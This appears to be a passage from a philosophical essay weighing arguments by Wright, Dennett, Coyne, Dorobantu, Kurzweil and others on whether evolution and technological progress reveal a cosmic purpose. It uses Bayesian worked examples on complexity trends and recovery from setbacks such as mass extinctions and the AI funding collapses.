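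### From a direction to a purpose

In 2004 Wright announced that Dennett, a firm atheist, had conceded on video that life on Earth shows signs of a higher purpose. Dennett had agreed that if evolution shared certain properties with the growth of an organism, this would be some evidence of design. Wright believed Dennett had already accepted that evolution has those properties. Dennett replied in The Dish's *FROM DANIEL DENNETT* (2004) that he had agreed only to the conditional, and had always denied that evolution has them.

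His reason bears directly on premise 4. A squirrel's egg develops reliably because natural selection acted on enormous numbers of earlier eggs and kept the ones that worked. Life on Earth as a whole has not gone through such selection, so Dennett describes its history as "movement toward functionality without design". If he is right, the squirrel's development gets its purpose from its ancestry, which an observer could miss by watching only the development itself. Wright's reproducing universes would give life on Earth a comparable ancestry, but there is no evidence that they exist. Wright concedes that biologists can compare many organisms, while anyone looking for a higher purpose has only one planet to study.

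Coyne's main complaint is that Wright has no evidence for anything beyond natural selection. He says that water molecules also "head" towards a complex and lovely crystal, but a snowflake has no purpose. For Coyne, a purpose requires a mind with foresight. This disagreement is partly about the word, because Wright uses it more broadly and would say that hearts have purposes. But Coyne also argues that showing something to be possible doesn't make it more probable, and this applies however we define "purpose".

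Wright had anticipated the complaint two days earlier, in his 2016 essay. He wrote that we understand physically how an egg becomes a squirrel, but still need to explain why there are eggs that can do this. Likewise, he argued, natural selection explains how the first living matter became the biosphere, but not why there was matter with that potential. The distinction is fair, but we know there is a further explanation for the squirrel because we know about its parents, whereas the physics of freezing water is enough to explain a snowflake. Wright's only evidence that life on Earth is more like the squirrel is their resemblance, and Dennett has given a good reason not to rely on it.

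Wright's second argument in the same essay avoids this problem by starting from consciousness. He reasons that if everything we do has a physical cause, feelings do nothing, so natural selection would not have favoured them. Yet feelings, the one feature of life that seems unnecessary, are in his view what give it meaning. If selection cannot explain feelings, that could at least favour purpose over selection. But people talk about their feelings, which is hard to explain if feelings do nothing. Chalmers put a version of this difficulty to Wright, who admits that he has no clear answer. Coyne expects neuroscience and evolutionary biology to explain feelings eventually.

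### What evolutionary science can support

McMullin thinks biologists can properly say that a liver has a purpose. They disagree about whether natural selection has one. Francisco Ayala thought its goal was reproductive fitness, whereas Mayr insisted that it preserves what succeeded in the past and has no goal for the future. But evolution as a whole also depends on asteroids, changes in climate and chance mutations, and McMullin thinks there is no scientific basis for saying that it has a purpose.

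He also thinks this does not affect belief in a creator. A human planner has to predict what a process will do, so the plan can fail if the process is unpredictable. But in the tradition that goes back to Augustine, God is outside time and makes the whole of history in a single act, so he has nothing to predict. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would then be no obstacle to God's plan. The plan would fit equally well whether humans were nearly certain to evolve or arose through a long series of accidents.

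This means that nothing a palaeontologist might discover could count against the belief. It also makes the belief no help in forecasting, because a purpose compatible with every possible past is presumably compatible with every possible future.

### A purpose other than intelligence

Dorobantu, a theologian, accepts that the universe has a purpose but denies that this purpose is to produce more and more intelligence. He argues against the idea, which he attributes to both Kurzweil and Lovelock, that humanity is a midwife whose role is to deliver superintelligent machines and then make way for them. In the Christian tradition he defends, the universe "awakens" when it gives rise to a conscious being who can enter a relationship with God. People can already do this, so evolution doesn't need a further step, and turning the galaxies into computers wouldn't bring the goal any closer.

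He asks the believers in the midwife role what would happen once intelligence had filled the universe. They don't say what it would be for. They also can't assume that such a universe would be conscious, because a machine might outwit us without feeling or understanding anything. He also worries about the effect on people now. If spreading intelligence were the highest good, someone who refused to merge with a machine would be hindering it, and a human life might be valued only for what it contributed.

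Dorobantu's scientific objection is that we see no sign of other civilisations. If the universe strongly favoured intelligence, another civilisation should have started filling it by now, since it is about 13.8 billion years old. Kurzweil and Lovelock both reply that we are the first. Kurzweil admits that this is extremely improbable, but argues that somebody has to be first. Dorobantu prefers the explanation that intelligent life hardly ever arises, which is difficult to reconcile with a universe that is striving for it. The lack of other civilisations is less of a problem for his own view, since a purpose that requires one species capable of knowing God could be fulfilled on one planet.

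His alternative also rests on faith, as he says, but it shows a weakness in inferring an end from a direction. Someone who had never seen an adult, and who measured a child every year until the age of ten, might predict that the child would become a giant. The growth is real and has a biological function, but it stops. Wright allows that the biosphere may be at an early stage, like a three-year-old who shows no sign yet of having children, in which case its history so far is a poor guide to its purpose.

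### When a trend becomes a doctrine

In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Sarosiek (2025) accuses him of the opposite mistake, treating a trend as if it had to continue. She writes that his law of accelerating returns has become "a doctrine of faith, a secular teleology of progress". On her reading, technology takes over the role that evolution used to play, and Kurzweil assumes that it will solve the problems it creates. She points to an imaginary conversation in the book in which a sceptic called Cassandra asks whether he really expects a neural network to exceed all human abilities by 2029, and he answers only "Correct."

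The charge fits Kurzweil's tone and his confidence that progress will be good for us, but it fits his dates less well. People who hold a doctrine usually avoid giving a date by which it could be proved wrong, and Kurzweil has committed to a year that is now close. Sarosiek's own remark that language models lack commonsense reasoning has held up worse than Kurzweil's prediction.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Bess objects that visions like those of Hegel, Teilhard and Kurzweil are "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because we would have to stand outside history to check them. That is true of the claim that the universe has a destiny, but Bess also tests one of Kurzweil's claims by arithmetic. If the twentieth century's progress takes 14 years to repeat, then seven, then three and a half, after about 27 years the same progress would take less than eight hours. Bess calls this absurd, and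 anyone still alive then could check whether he is right.

### What the trend does to the odds

We can use Bayes's rule to work out how much the long growth of complexity should count in favour of a cosmic purpose. We multiply our starting odds of a purpose by the probability of that growth if there is a purpose, divided by its probability if there is none.

Imagine 1,000 planets with simple life. On 200 of them evolution serves a purpose, and on the other 800 there is only natural selection. Suppose 90% of each group go on to produce intelligent life, which gives 180 planets with a purpose and 720 without. Someone on one of these 900 planets who looks back over its history should think there is a 20% chance that its evolution serves a purpose, the same as before they looked. The result would be the same if the rate were 1% in both groups, so even a very unlikely trend is no evidence of purpose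 if it is equally unlikely with or without one.

The trend supports Wright's conclusion only if it is less likely without a purpose. If only 45% of the planets without a purpose produced intelligent life, there would be 360 of them alongside 180 with a purpose, and the chance of a purpose would rise from 20% to a third (180 in 540). But Wright's first premise is that natural selection alone was very likely to produce intelligence. If that likelihood is 95%, then even if a purpose makes intelligence certain, 200 planets with a purpose and 760 without would produce it, and the chance of a purpose would rise from 20% to just under 21%. A stronger defence of Wright's first two premises therefore makes the trend weaker evidence for his conclusion.

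He could answer that his evidence is the existence of matter that could evolve in this way, rather than the trend itself. For that to count as evidence, we would need to know how likely such matter was in a universe without a purpose, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. Nagel avoids the original objection because he denies that ordinary physics made minds likely, but he needs the same unknown probability.

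Even a successful argument for purpose might not change a forecast. Suppose machine intelligence has a 70% chance of growing for the rest of the century, with or without a purpose in evolution. The forecast is then 70%, whatever we believe about purpose. If a purpose raised the chance to 90%, someone who thought a purpose was 20% likely should forecast 74%. They could justify even that four-point increase only by saying what the purpose makes more likely.

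### Recovery after a disturbance

Wright's comparison with a plant suggests that a purpose might make recovery from setbacks more likely. If evolution is heading for greater intelligence as a plant grows towards light, it should get back on course after a setback. Suppose the chance of recovery from any particular setback is 90% if there is a purpose and 60% if there are only ordinary causes. Each recovery then multiplies the odds of a purpose by 1.5, and each failure divides them by four. After two recoveries and one failure, a 20% chance of a purpose would have fallen to about 12%. The figures are invented, but the hypothesis has some content because failures to recover would make it less probable.

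Life has recovered from every mass extinction so far. The worst, at the end of the Permian period about 252 million years ago, killed up to 96% of marine species, and the seas later held more species than before. Natural selection predicts this as well as purpose does, because the survivors face fewer competitors and can spread into the places left empty. This kind of recovery is probably close to 90% likely under both hypotheses.

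The record for intelligence is less clear. Dinosaurs dominated the land for well over 100 million years without, in Gould's view, moving towards markedly larger brains. He concluded that consciousness would not have evolved on Earth if an asteroid had not removed them. If so, this disturbance put evolution on course for intelligence rather than diverting it. Even then, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains for about ten million years after the impact. Large brains evolved later, in several lineages separately, probably as competition increased.

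Technology has sometimes stalled for a long time. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, more than 2,000 years ago. Europeans are not known to have made gearing of similar complexity again until the great clocks of the fourteenth century. Airlines stopped flying passengers faster than sound when Concorde retired in 2003 and have not resumed.

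AI is a better example of a technology recovering from setbacks. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised too much, and the field recovered by using neural networks instead of hand-written rules. What people wanted can explain this persistence and plasticity without a purpose in the universe. Researchers still wanted intelligent machines, and people who wanted better video games had paid for the chips that made large networks practical. Concorde failed to recover because too few people would pay for fast, noisy flights that burned so much fuel. In both cases, what people wanted would have been a better guide to the outcome than any general tendency of technology to advance.

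An assurance that intelligence will eventually recover from a setback is also of little use to someone planning for the next twenty years if the recovery could take a thousand years, or ten million. The recovery might not include those who suffered the setback, just as the later evolution of flight in bats did not bring back the extinct pterosaurs.

Kurzweil's merger, Lovelock's peaceful retirement and Land's world without people would all serve a purpose that aimed only at intelligence equally well.
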